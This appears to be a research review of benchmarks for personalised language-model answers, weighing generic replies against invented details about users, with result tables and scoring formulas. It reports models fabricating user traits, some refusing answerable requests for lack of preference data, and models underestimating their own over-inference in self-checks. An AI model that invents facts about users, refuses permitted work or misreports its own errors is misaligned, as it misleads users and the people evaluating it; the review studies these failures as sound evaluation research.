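| Llama 3 8B | All 20 | 10 | 85 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | All 20 | 12 | 46 | – | – |
| o1-preview | Restaurants | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |
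| GPT-4o | Restaurants | 7 | 98 | 5 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Restaurants | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Restaurants | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |

The paper's main result is that accuracy falls below 10% after 10 turns for most models. This holds for preferences the user mentions in passing, where five of the six models tested on all topics averaged between 6% and 10%. For preferences stated outright, the averages were between 10% and 17%.

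At 10 turns, the reminder helped every model, and most of them greatly, so they could usually retrieve the preference but didn't unless prompted. At 300 turns it helped much less, except with o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than the older Claude 3 Sonnet, which got 96% on the same restaurant questions at 10 turns. The accuracy figures don't show whether the newer model recommended unsuitable restaurants or refused to recommend any.

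### How prompts changed the errors

The breakdown of errors is the most important result for the conflict between generic answers and fabrication. Without a special prompt, most errors were generic recommendations that ignored the preference. Zhao and colleagues then tried the reminder and two other prompting methods. In one, the model criticised its first reply and revised it to fit the preference better. In the other, it read five examples of good personalised answers before answering.

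All three methods reduced generic violations, but the remaining errors included more invented preferences and refusals. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on the grounds that it had no information about the user's preferences. The Mistral models refused less often. Invented preferences and unhelpful replies both became more frequent as conversations got longer.

The likely explanation is that the prompts tell a model that a preference exists without helping it find that preference. A model that can't find it can either make one up or admit that it can't comply. The multiple-choice version of PrefEval provides some evidence for this. When models criticised their own choices but had failed to retrieve the preference, they tended to invent one and switch to another option at random.

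The error counts probably understate how often models invented preferences, because they leave out inventions that led to acceptable advice. Another flaw inflates the counts. The unrelated talk comes from other people's conversations, but the model receives it as part of this user's history. If the model attributes a detail from that talk to the user, the judge will count it as a hallucination, even though the model relied on the history it was given. Longer histories contain more such details, which may explain part of the rise.

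Retrieval did better than prompting in this respect. Mistral 8x7B invented fewer preferences when the researchers gave it the five past exchanges most similar to the query. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy at 300 turns was 70% with retrieval and 55% with the reminder. So the pressure to personalise causes fewer errors when the model's context includes the relevant facts.

PrefEval has no items in which the user has never stated a preference, so it can't show how the reminder would affect responses to such a user. The phrase "my preference" would refer to nothing, and the model would presumably be more likely to invent one.

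### How far to trust the judge

Zhao and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen evaluations by hand and found that the judge was wrong in 5% of them. With a sample of that size, the true error rate is plausibly between about 3% and 9%. An error of a few points hardly matters when a reminder raises accuracy from 13% to 99%. It matters more for the lowest scores. If the judge wrongly passed 5% of replies, those mistakes could account for over half of an accuracy of 8%.

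The check also measures only whether the judge followed its instructions, not whether people would agree with them. If the judge passed the ghost-story reply, it would be applying the rules correctly.

### Later scores and uses

Newer models score higher than older ones when given no reminder, although the scores are not directly comparable. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.7% for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over PrefEval's three forms of preference. The paper's training method raised this to 75.4%. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and a frozen copy of the model compares them in pairs, checking the conversation for evidence that favours one of the two. The best-supported answer receives the reward.

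Three of the rival methods that Ong and colleagues tested instead reward a model for agreeing with its other answers. All three lowered the model's PrefEval score, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. These small drops are what one would expect if a model's most common answer is often the generic one.

*From Volume to Value* (Lee, Kim and Gong, 2026) also used PrefEval's metrics and its method of writing questions for three new benchmarks, with 4,480 questions about recommendations, debates and explanations. The paper's memory system, which stores only material relevant to a user's preferences, raised accuracy by 18.8 points over the best alternative. Under PrefEval's rules, this gain means that replies conflicted with preferences less often, but it doesn't show whether they also contained more invented details.

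### A scale for personalisation and a flag for fabrication

*The Severance Problem* scores personalisation and fabrication separately. Its test combines 10 fictional people with 30 requests for advice. For each request, the researchers listed facts that would make an answer more personal, and "decision-flip" facts that could change which answer is safe. The judge, GPT-5.2, sees these lists and the person's full profile, and rates how well the reply fits the person:

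| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Contradicts the profile or the question, or refuses despite having enough information |
| 2 | Generic |
| 3 | Personal in part, but elsewhere generic or more certain than the evidence allows |
| 4 | Fits the person or asks the right questions, with one or two overconfident claims or generic gaps at most |
| 5 | Supports every claim and raises the specific unknowns that could change the decision |

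This scale alone doesn't separate replies that are too vague from replies that assume too much. A score of 3 could mean either, and refusals share the lowest score with false claims about the user. The judge therefore also records whether the reply contains a hallucination, meaning a specific detail about the user that contradicts the profile or that the model made up. A well-tailored reply with one invented detail could score 4 and still be flagged for hallucination.

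The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the percentage of replies with a hallucination. Each entry covers 300 replies.

| Model | No information about the user | Memory | Memory with unknowns marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.20 (0.0) | 3.58 (3.7) | 3.79 (2.3) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.03 (0.3) | 3.00 (4.7) | 2.99 (1.7) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.12 (1.0) | 3.24 (8.3) | 3.43 (2.3) |
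| Gemma-4 31B | 2.07 (0.3) | 3.77 (4.3) | 3.81 (3.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.10 (0.0) | 3.68 (11.7) | 3.74 (4.0) |

With memory, every model gave more personalised replies but also hallucinated more. For the last column, the researchers sorted the same memory under headings such as health, finances and personal history, and marked what remained unknown. They also told the model to name important unknowns briefly and ask whether they mattered. Hallucinations fell in all five models, with almost no loss of personalisation. The replies became slightly less useful, by 0.1 to 0.3 points on another five-point scale, partly because the models asked questions before committing to advice.

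The hallucination figures are less reliable than the personalisation scores. The judge is meant to assess whether a model could have inferred a detail from what it was given, but the judge is given the full profile, not the short summary in the model's memory. If a model guesses a fact that happens to be in the profile, the judge will probably not mark it as a hallucination. Two people compared 50 pairs of replies for personalisation and agreed with the judge 97% of the time, but the researchers did not check its hallucination judgements this way.

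### When generic advice is unsafe

*The Severance Problem* also argues that a generic answer can harm a particular user. A standard marathon training plan is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with a heart condition. One of the fictional users, Amara, is 28 and sometimes feels tightness in her chest. Claude Sonnet 4 had this in its memory when she asked how to begin marathon training, but it recommended the training as a way to relieve stress and didn't mention the symptom. When the unknowns were marked, it raised the symptom before offering a plan.

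However, the scoring rule for harm partly undermines this argument. The judge may record harm only when a reply recommends a specific action that puts this person at risk, and must record none if the reply is generic. A standard marathon plan for Amara could therefore count as harmless. The judge was stricter in practice, recording harm in 5 to 19% of replies from models that had no information about the user beyond the question. But it is unclear how much unsafe generic advice the measure still misses.

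### Preference questions beside unanswerable ones

LongMemEval uses separate questions to check for generic answers and hallucinations. For its 30 preference questions, the judge compares the reply with a description of what a good personalised answer would contain. For its 30 unanswerable questions, the model should abstain. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested several memory systems on both sets, using their own versions of the judge's instructions. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed.

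| Memory system | Preference questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Letta | 43.3 | 86.7 |
| HippoRAG | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| MilaMem | 63.3 | 83.3 |
| Mem0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Either column alone would be misleading. The model without a memory passed every unanswerable question but only one preference question. Every system with a memory did better on preference questions and worse on unanswerable ones. Differences among the four systems are less reliable, because one question is worth 3.3 points.

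LongMemEval's overall accuracy largely hides a failure to abstain, because only 6% of its 500 questions are unanswerable. A model that never abstained would lose at most six percentage points. On the preference questions, the reply doesn't have to cover everything in the description, and the judge has no separate check for invented details. A reply that uses something the model knew about the user can therefore pass even if it also contains false claims.

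### Rules against evasive replies

In some tests, the judge is explicitly instructed to mark down evasive answers. BEAM, a test of memory over very long conversations, scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on several separate criteria. In the version that Goel and colleagues used, a refusal scores zero and a vague generic answer scores lower than a specific one. Some criteria concern things the reply should leave out, and a reply meets these only if it also answers the question, so a model couldn't satisfy "does not recommend jazz" by refusing to recommend anything.

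These rules did not stop generic answers from passing. Without memory, the model passed 78 to 83% of BEAM's preference questions, depending on conversation length. The best memory systems passed 96 to 100%, so most of the score did not depend on remembering the user. Without memory, the model almost never passed questions that asked for a specific fact from the conversation.

One reason may be that a generic answer can still be detailed. The itinerary with beignets and Preservation Hall is an example, and a judge looking for vagueness would find nothing wrong with it. PrefEval has no specific rule against generic answers, but it catches more of them because the usual answer to its questions conflicts with the user's preference. The choice of questions seems to matter more here than the instructions to the judge.

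Penalising refusals can also conflict with rewarding honest abstention. BEAM includes questions that a model should decline to answer because the conversation lacks the information. The model without a memory passed only 9 to 13% of these, although it had passed all of LongMemEval's unanswerable questions. The cause may be the rule that a refusal scores zero, or something else, such as criteria that require more than a plain "I don't know". The scores aren't enough to tell which.

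Goel and colleagues use an even more lopsided rule for LoCoMo, another test of memory for long conversations. If the reference answer contains a fact, a reply that admits to not knowing it is marked wrong. A reply with at least one correct item passes, and extra detail never counts against it. Suppose a user has mentioned only a love of pottery and later asks which hobbies they have talked about. A model that lists pottery, chess and sailing would pass, but one that says it isn't sure would fail.

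STALE tests whether a model detects that its information about a user is out of date. When the user asks for a plan or a recommendation, the judge must fail replies that rely on the old fact or are too generic. Without a memory, the model still passed 24% of these 400 questions, compared with 71% when it had the stored history in its context window. The rule also gives the same failing mark to replies that use an outdated fact and replies that use no facts about the user. Developers need to tell these apart, because an outdated fact calls for better updating of the memory, while a generic reply may mean that the model never received the new information.

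## How fabrication about the user is detected

A grader can find invented details reliably only if it compares every claim about the user with the whole history. PrefEval's judge checks against only one known preference. The result depends heavily on what counts as support, because a good personalised answer often goes a little beyond what the user said.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A grader, usually a judge model, splits the answer into separate claims about the user, looks for support for each one in the history, and labels it accordingly. Suppose a model tells the New Orleans visitor, "As an accountant who loves ghost stories, you should take the cemetery tour, which costs $25." The history supports the claim that the user is an accountant but contains nothing about ghost stories, so that second claim is a fabrication. The price is a claim about the tour, which the grader would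 have to check with the tour company, and a wrong price would be an ordinary factual error.

One sentence can mix true and invented details, so it matters to split it before checking. In *HaluMem*, a test of memory systems, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tell their judge to break each stored note into its smallest factual units, such as a name, a budget or a meeting time. A unit counts as supported only if the conversation states or implies it, and the judge must pay attention to negations, quantities, dates and who the statement is about. A note with both supported and unsupported units gets half marks.

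When a user's history is long, the hard part of checking a claim about them is finding the messages that support it. *RealCompanion* (2026) uses ten people's real conversations with a companion app over 36 to 120 days. It has systems write a profile of each person and cite the messages each entry is based on. A grader can then read those messages instead of searching the whole history, though it still has to check that they support the entry.

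An unsupported claim about the user is a fabrication even if it happens to be true. The visitor may love ghost stories, but the model had no way of knowing that.

### MirageBench

Sun and colleagues built their benchmark, MirageBench, around this distinction. It has 150 fictional people, each with a profile of 15 attributes. The model sees only three facts about each person, typically a job and a hobby or two. One set reads: "I work as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle", "I went rock climbing last weekend and it was amazing!" and "My cat Pixel knocked over my coffee this morning."

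The model then carries out six tasks for each person. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, extracts the claims about the user and gives each one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example claim | What the user had revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | The user enjoys rock climbing | Had an amazing time rock climbing |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | The user might be a night owl | Was still watching anime at 4am |
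| Stereotype | Relies on what people in some group are like | The user's flat has a modern, functional design | Is a software engineer |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | The user wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | Climbs and has a cat |

The last two labels count as over-inference. The judge also receives the full profile, but may use it only to record separately whether a claim is accurate.

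To validate the judge, one person labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which model had written them. The two agreed on 89.8% of the exact labels, and on 95% of the decisions about whether a claim went beyond the evidence. The judge was slightly lenient, accepting 14 claims that the person rejected and rejecting six that the person accepted. If the same pattern held across the benchmark, the person would have put the average rate of over-inference at about 46%, rather than the judge's 41.6%. The person labelled claims that the judge had already extracted, so the exercise did not test the extraction step.

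The table shows results for all 12 models as percentages of each model's claims. The last column is each model's own estimate of its over-inference, explained below.

| Model | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.4 | 30.2 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
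| GPT-4o-mini | 26.6 | 28.3 | 7.1 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 25.5 | 29.9 | 10.3 | 34.3 | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 23.7 | 31.8 | 11.8 | 32.7 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.9 | 32.0 | 12.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 24.9 | 34.0 | 12.8 | 28.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6 | 34.9 | 9.4 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
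| GPT-5.4-nano | 30.9 | 31.5 | 8.6 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Claude-Opus-4-6 | 25.9 | 38.7 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 27.9 | 37.0 | 11.3 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 43.2 |

The share of grounded claims hardly varies between models, so the ranking depends mostly on how many of the other claims the judge called reasonable. This was the judge's least reliable label. The person agreed with 79 of its 100 "reasonable" labels, compared with 99 of the grounded ones and 96 of the fabricated ones, so small differences between models mean little. The second-best model also comes from the same family as the judge, and the researchers did not try a second judge.

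A model with a lower rate of unsupported claims can still produce more of them in total. GPT-5.4-nano has a higher rate than Gemini-3.1-pro, but it made far fewer claims overall, so it produced about 2,900 unsupported claims, compared with about 4,500 for Gemini.

Sun and colleagues divided the 150 people into those who fit stereotypes about their job or background, those who defy them and those who do neither. Over-inference was 44.8% for the first group, 37.0% for the second and 43.9% for the third. The researchers attribute the gap to models' use of stereotypes. Another possible explanation is that the facts about unusual people are more informative. For example, a model can write plenty about one of them, a kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds, without inventing anything.

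### Do the tasks demand invention?

The rate of over-inference depended more on the task than on the model:

| Task | Grounded (%) | Reasonable (%) | Over-inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0 | 27.2 | 57.8 |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0 | 39.8 | 48.2 |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 26.0 | 35.3 | 38.7 |
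| Write a dating profile | 34.0 | 37.5 | 28.5 |
| Choose a $100 birthday present | 40.0 | 32.9 | 27.0 |

A model can base a climber's birthday present on the climbing, but it can't work out what someone's home looks like from three facts about a job, a hobby and a cat. It also has to make the letter "convincing" without any evidence of the user's achievements at work, and its instructions include "be specific and personalized". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of these genres practically oblige a model to fabricate. The 41.6% average therefore measures what models do under pressure to personalise from very little, and it probably overstates how much they invent in ordinary conversations.

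Models were much more careful when asked simply what they could infer from the three facts, and the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6% of their claims incorrect. A claim can be unsupported without being incorrect, so these figures may not be directly comparable with the rates above. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the models could often detect that a claim was doubtful but made it anyway because the task called for one.

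A generic answer could score perfectly on some of the tasks. For example, a model could recommend the same present to everyone and add only "You mentioned that you enjoy climbing", which is grounded.

On other tasks, a generic answer would do badly. Warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants would suit almost any home, but they count as fabricated in a description of this user's home. The answer is both generic and invented, and only abstaining or asking a question would avoid the penalty. Even claims that the request implies can count as fabricated. When a user asked for a weekend itinerary, both the judge and the human annotator labelled "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated, because none of the three facts mentioned a trip. Sun and colleagues concede that this inflates the fabrication rates for such tasks.

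### Can models check themselves?

After each task, the model labelled the claims in its own answer using the same four categories. Models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Qwen3-8B, which reported the least, had the most according to the judge.

This is weak evidence of a general pattern, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. The result also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and the correlation among the other ten models is only −0.33. The models and the judge also split answers into claims differently. For example, GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims in each of its answers, while the judge found 12.

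Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model than for comparing models. When an answer from the half that the judge rated worse was paired with one from the better half, the model's own estimate of fabrication was higher for the worse answer 58 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. A developer could therefore use a model's self-check to choose which of its answers to review, but not to decide which model invents least.

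### When a reasonable inference counts as fabrication

Most disagreements about what counts as fabrication concern inferences. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memories (facts extracted from what the user wrote) from inferences (conclusions the user never stated). A request for help with a sick-leave email reveals that the user wants time off, but a model might also infer something about the user's health or relationship with a manager.

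A strict rule accepts only what the user stated or clearly implied. HaluMem's judge applies such a rule to stored notes and may not use outside knowledge or assumptions. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) is more lenient. It scores a model's reasoning about unstated preferences, and bolder inferences can score higher. A logical but "fairly obvious" inference gets 0.4 to 0.69, while a "highly creative leap" that uncovers a hidden motivation gets 0.9 or more, provided it is plausible. An inference that contradicts the user's profile gets a negative score.

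Consider the user who was still watching anime at 4am. The table shows how three claims would probably fare under each rule:

| Claim | HaluMem's rule for notes | MirageBench | Scale for unstated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| You were up at 4am watching anime | Supported | Grounded | Nothing to score |
| You may be a night owl | Unsupported | Reasonable | Middling, because it is obvious |
| You stay up late to escape a stressful job | Unsupported | Fabricated | Possibly high, if the judge finds it plausible |

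One late night doesn't establish that the user is a night owl, as they may have had an early start every other day that month. The claim could still be useful, because a model planning this user's weekend might leave the mornings free, which many people would consider good personalisation.

The average failure rate on MirageBench depends heavily on which claims are allowed to pass. It would be 74% if only grounded claims passed. It is 42% under the benchmark's own rule, and would be 31% if stereotypes also passed.

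Some tests of personalisation require inferences that a strict hallucination check would reject. One is PersonaMem-v2, by Jiang and colleagues, from which MirageBench takes 70 of its fictional people. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes the PersonaMem-v2 task as combining scattered choices, reactions and habits into a preference that the user never states. Inferring that preference may take more than the single step that MirageBench allows.

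HaluMem contains both approaches. It includes 746 questions about how a user's known preferences would apply in a new situation. In one, the history shows that a man called Martin has come to appreciate extreme sports, and the question is what new physical activity he might like to try. The expected answer is "Other extreme sports." A system that answered "I don't know" would fail, but a system that stored the expected answer as a note might well have had the note marked as unsupported under the strict rule.

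It makes sense to be stricter about notes than about answers, because a wrong guess does limited harm in one answer but can affect many later ones if it is stored in a note. Sun and colleagues recommend recording whether each note is something the user stated, an inference with a link to its evidence, or neither. A model could then treat inferences without evidence as hypotheses.

Users don't seem to object to inferences as such. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences from their chat histories. The participants reacted with more curiosity than distress, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some of the uncomfortable inferences misrepresented the participants, and others were accurate but private or not worth knowing. Checking whether the chat history supports an inference would catch many of the misrepresentations, but it would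 not catch accurate inferences that the user wanted to keep private.

Claim-by-claim checks also miss assumptions that a response relies on but doesn't state. If a model plans late starts without explaining why, it makes no explicit claim about the user, so the grader has nothing to label. The same plan introduced with "Since you're a night owl" could fail. A strict check therefore favours responses that leave their assumptions unstated, which makes the assumptions harder for users to correct.

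### Errors in storing, updating and answering

Invented details can build up in a model's memory. In a small trial, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation with two fictional users. GPT-5.5's list of inferred attributes grew from about 18 to 125. The model kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The instruction to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them encouraged growth, but this message did contradict the entry.

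HaluMem tests where such errors enter a memory system. Its 20 simulated users have conversations with an assistant, averaging about 160,000 tokens each, in which their jobs, health and tastes change over 10 to 20 years. Chen and colleagues specify 14,948 details that a system should store, 3,122 of which are updates, and ask 3,467 questions. Eight annotators checked 700 of the conversations and found that 95.7% of the details and question-answer pairs they reviewed were correct.

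An error can arise when the system stores a detail about the user, updates it, or answers a question. In one example of a storage error, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an old dislike, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". An update fails if the system keeps an old health status after the user reports a change. When answering, the system could call a newly promoted senior researcher a "lead research scientist". The test conversations also include 2,648 false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms, to check whether the system stores them.

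GPT-4o wrote the answers from the retrieved notes and also judged them. It labelled an answer an omission if the answer was incomplete or the model said it didn't know something that was in the history, and a hallucination if the answer contradicted the history or stated a fact that the history didn't contain. Chen and colleagues couldn't test the Zep system's storage because Zep doesn't provide access to all its stored notes.

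| Memory system | Details stored | False details ignored | Correct updates | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 54.7 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
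| Memobase | 14.6 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |

The system that stored the most answered best, and the one that stored the least answered worst and hallucinated most. Chen and colleagues conclude that many wrong answers start with poor storage. The pattern fits this explanation, though the table doesn't link individual answers to individual notes.

A system can score well on several of these measures because it forgets. Memobase ignored more false details than any other system, but it also failed to store most of the true ones. Systems made the wrong change in at most about 1% of updates, mainly because they missed most updates. A second version of the test added unrelated conversation to bring each history to about a million tokens. The share of details that Mem0 stored then fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. Judged by hallucinations alone, Mem0 would seem to have improved slightly, because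 its rate of hallucinated answers fell from 19.2% to 17.3%, but its omissions rose from 27.8% to 54.6%.

HaluMem can reveal this problem because it labels omissions and hallucinations separately. But the prompts for most of the systems asked for answers of no more than five or six words, so the test provides little evidence about longer advice. Its judge also ignores an irrelevant invented detail if it doesn't change the conclusion, whereas MirageBench would count it.

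### When personalisation causes errors about the world

Even accurate details about a user can lead a model to make a factual mistake. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) counts an error as caused by personalisation if the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. Its benchmark, PFQABench, has 1,000 questions, half that need the history and half about general facts. In one experiment, small language models played students and asked larger ones, acting as teachers, about 100 factual questions. The students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had access to a user's history. Human students might notice some of the mistakes, so the effect on people could be smaller.

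PERG, from Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, tests whether a preference about style lowers accuracy. It takes 7,208 multiple-choice questions from three established tests of knowledge and reasoning and adds a preference such as "I prefer answers that provide context and background information." This should change the explanation but not the answer. The main measure is the breakage rate:

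breakage = 1 − (questions answered correctly both with and without the preference) / (questions answered correctly without it).

In one case, a model correctly said that a cat can die only once, but chose "A cat has nine lives" when the user wanted context and background. This kind of breakage ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 26% for Mistral-7B among models from 2025 and earlier.

However, these errors may have little to do with tailoring the answer. The researchers also gave some models five irrelevant preferences, such as a taste for vegan skincare, and these often did as much damage as a relevant one. Any extra text in the prompt might have a similar effect. A fair test would include a control prompt with unrelated text that isn't about the user.

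The proposed remedy is to write the answer without the preference and then edit it to fit. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong and the percentage of those questions on which the model failed to follow the preference.

| Model | Wrong, relevant preference | Wrong, irrelevant preferences | Wrong, after editing | Preference not followed | Not followed, after editing |
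|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.6 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.8 | 13.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8 | 20.6 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 20.6 | 30.9 | 12.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4 | – | 2.4 | 7.2 | 26.1 |
| Janus 7B | 21.9 | 44.1 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 87.4 |

The paper highlights four models for which editing reduced the combined rate of both failures. For Qwen3 8B and Janus 7B, editing prevented most factual errors, but many more answers didn't follow the preference. 87% of Janus's answers didn't follow it, so they became more accurate mainly by becoming generic.

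## How the scoring rule decides between guessing and staying generic

When a model can't find the relevant fact about a user, it can guess or stay generic. Developers train and choose models partly by their test scores, so they tend to end up with models that do whichever scores better. Which one scores better depends on how many points the test gives for a correct specific answer, a generic answer and a fabricated one. Researchers have analysed this mainly for general-knowledge questions, where the alternative to guessing is "I don't know", but the same reasoning applies to generic answers.

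### Why guessing beats "I don't know" in most tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. Their main case is binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including abstaining. Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

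In the proof, saying "I don't know" always scores zero. The researchers assume that every question has a correct answer and a finite number of plausible answers, so at least one of those answers must have a probability above zero of being correct. The average score for giving that answer equals its probability of being correct, so it is higher than the score for saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and saying "I don't know" has none.

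The proof doesn't cover questions where the correct answer is to abstain, such as LongMemEval's false-premise questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the same work, that it does cover models that look things up before answering, as many personalised models do. If a search of the user's history finds nothing about music, binary grading still favours a model that guesses the user's taste over one that admits it doesn't know.

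On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10, much as judges grade personalised answers. Under its instructions, the judge gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with factual errors.

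### Setting a threshold with a penalty

The traditional remedy, familiar from school exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right will score on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the confidence threshold, *t*. To set a threshold of *t*, the test designer needs a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, 0.75 requires 3 and 0.9 requires 9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds. A designer can get the same thresholds without negative marks by scoring wrong answers zero and giving *t* points for abstaining.

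The new part of the proposal is to state with each question how the test scores errors and abstentions, which the Nature article calls an "open-rubric" evaluation. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, for example, the prompt would tell the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to match, so one that suits one penalty will do badly under another. Stating the penalty could in principle allow one model to do best under all of them.

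To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four models with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Each table cell gives the score without the safeguard, then with it. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
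|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule wasn't stated, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every net score, whether or not the prompt stated the rule, so the penalty is the main reason to adopt it. But stating the rule also made the models more careful, and raised Grok 4's net score without the safeguard from 0.02 to 0.22.

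The gains in the "told to guess" column don't show whether caution is compatible with high accuracy. Abstaining makes no sense there, so the researchers replaced the safeguard with a prompt that picks the better of two answers. The gains show only that a second attempt helps a little.

Stating the scoring rule in the prompt can also change which model ranks first. When the prompt told both smaller models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower in the ordinary test because it guessed less often, not because it had less knowledge.

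### Adding a penalty for generic answers

Kalai and colleagues don't consider tests that penalise generic answers. The extension below follows from the same calculation, but it does not come from their papers or any other published source.

Suppose a correct specific answer scores 1, a fabricated one −*f* and a generic one −*g*, with *g* no larger than *f*. If a specific answer has a probability *p* of being right, it scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*f* on average, and it beats the generic answer when

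*p* > (*f* − *g*) / (1 + *f*).

For example, suppose a user asks for evening plans in New Orleans, and the memory system returns a fragment of an old message that mentions jazz without making clear whether the user likes it. The model puts the chance that the user dislikes jazz at 60%. If fabrication costs 3 points, advice based on that dislike would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. A wild guess about the user with a 10% chance of being right would score −2.6. Whether either is worth making depends on the score for a generic answer:

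| Fabrication penalty *f* | Generic penalty *g* | Threshold | Better choice at 60% | Better choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | Generic | Generic |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Specific | Generic |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Specific | Specific |

A test that penalises both failures equally makes any guess worthwhile, however unlikely it is to be right. PAPerBench does this by scoring both kinds of wrong option zero. Increasing both penalties equally doesn't help, because the threshold for guessing stays at zero whenever *f* equals *g*.

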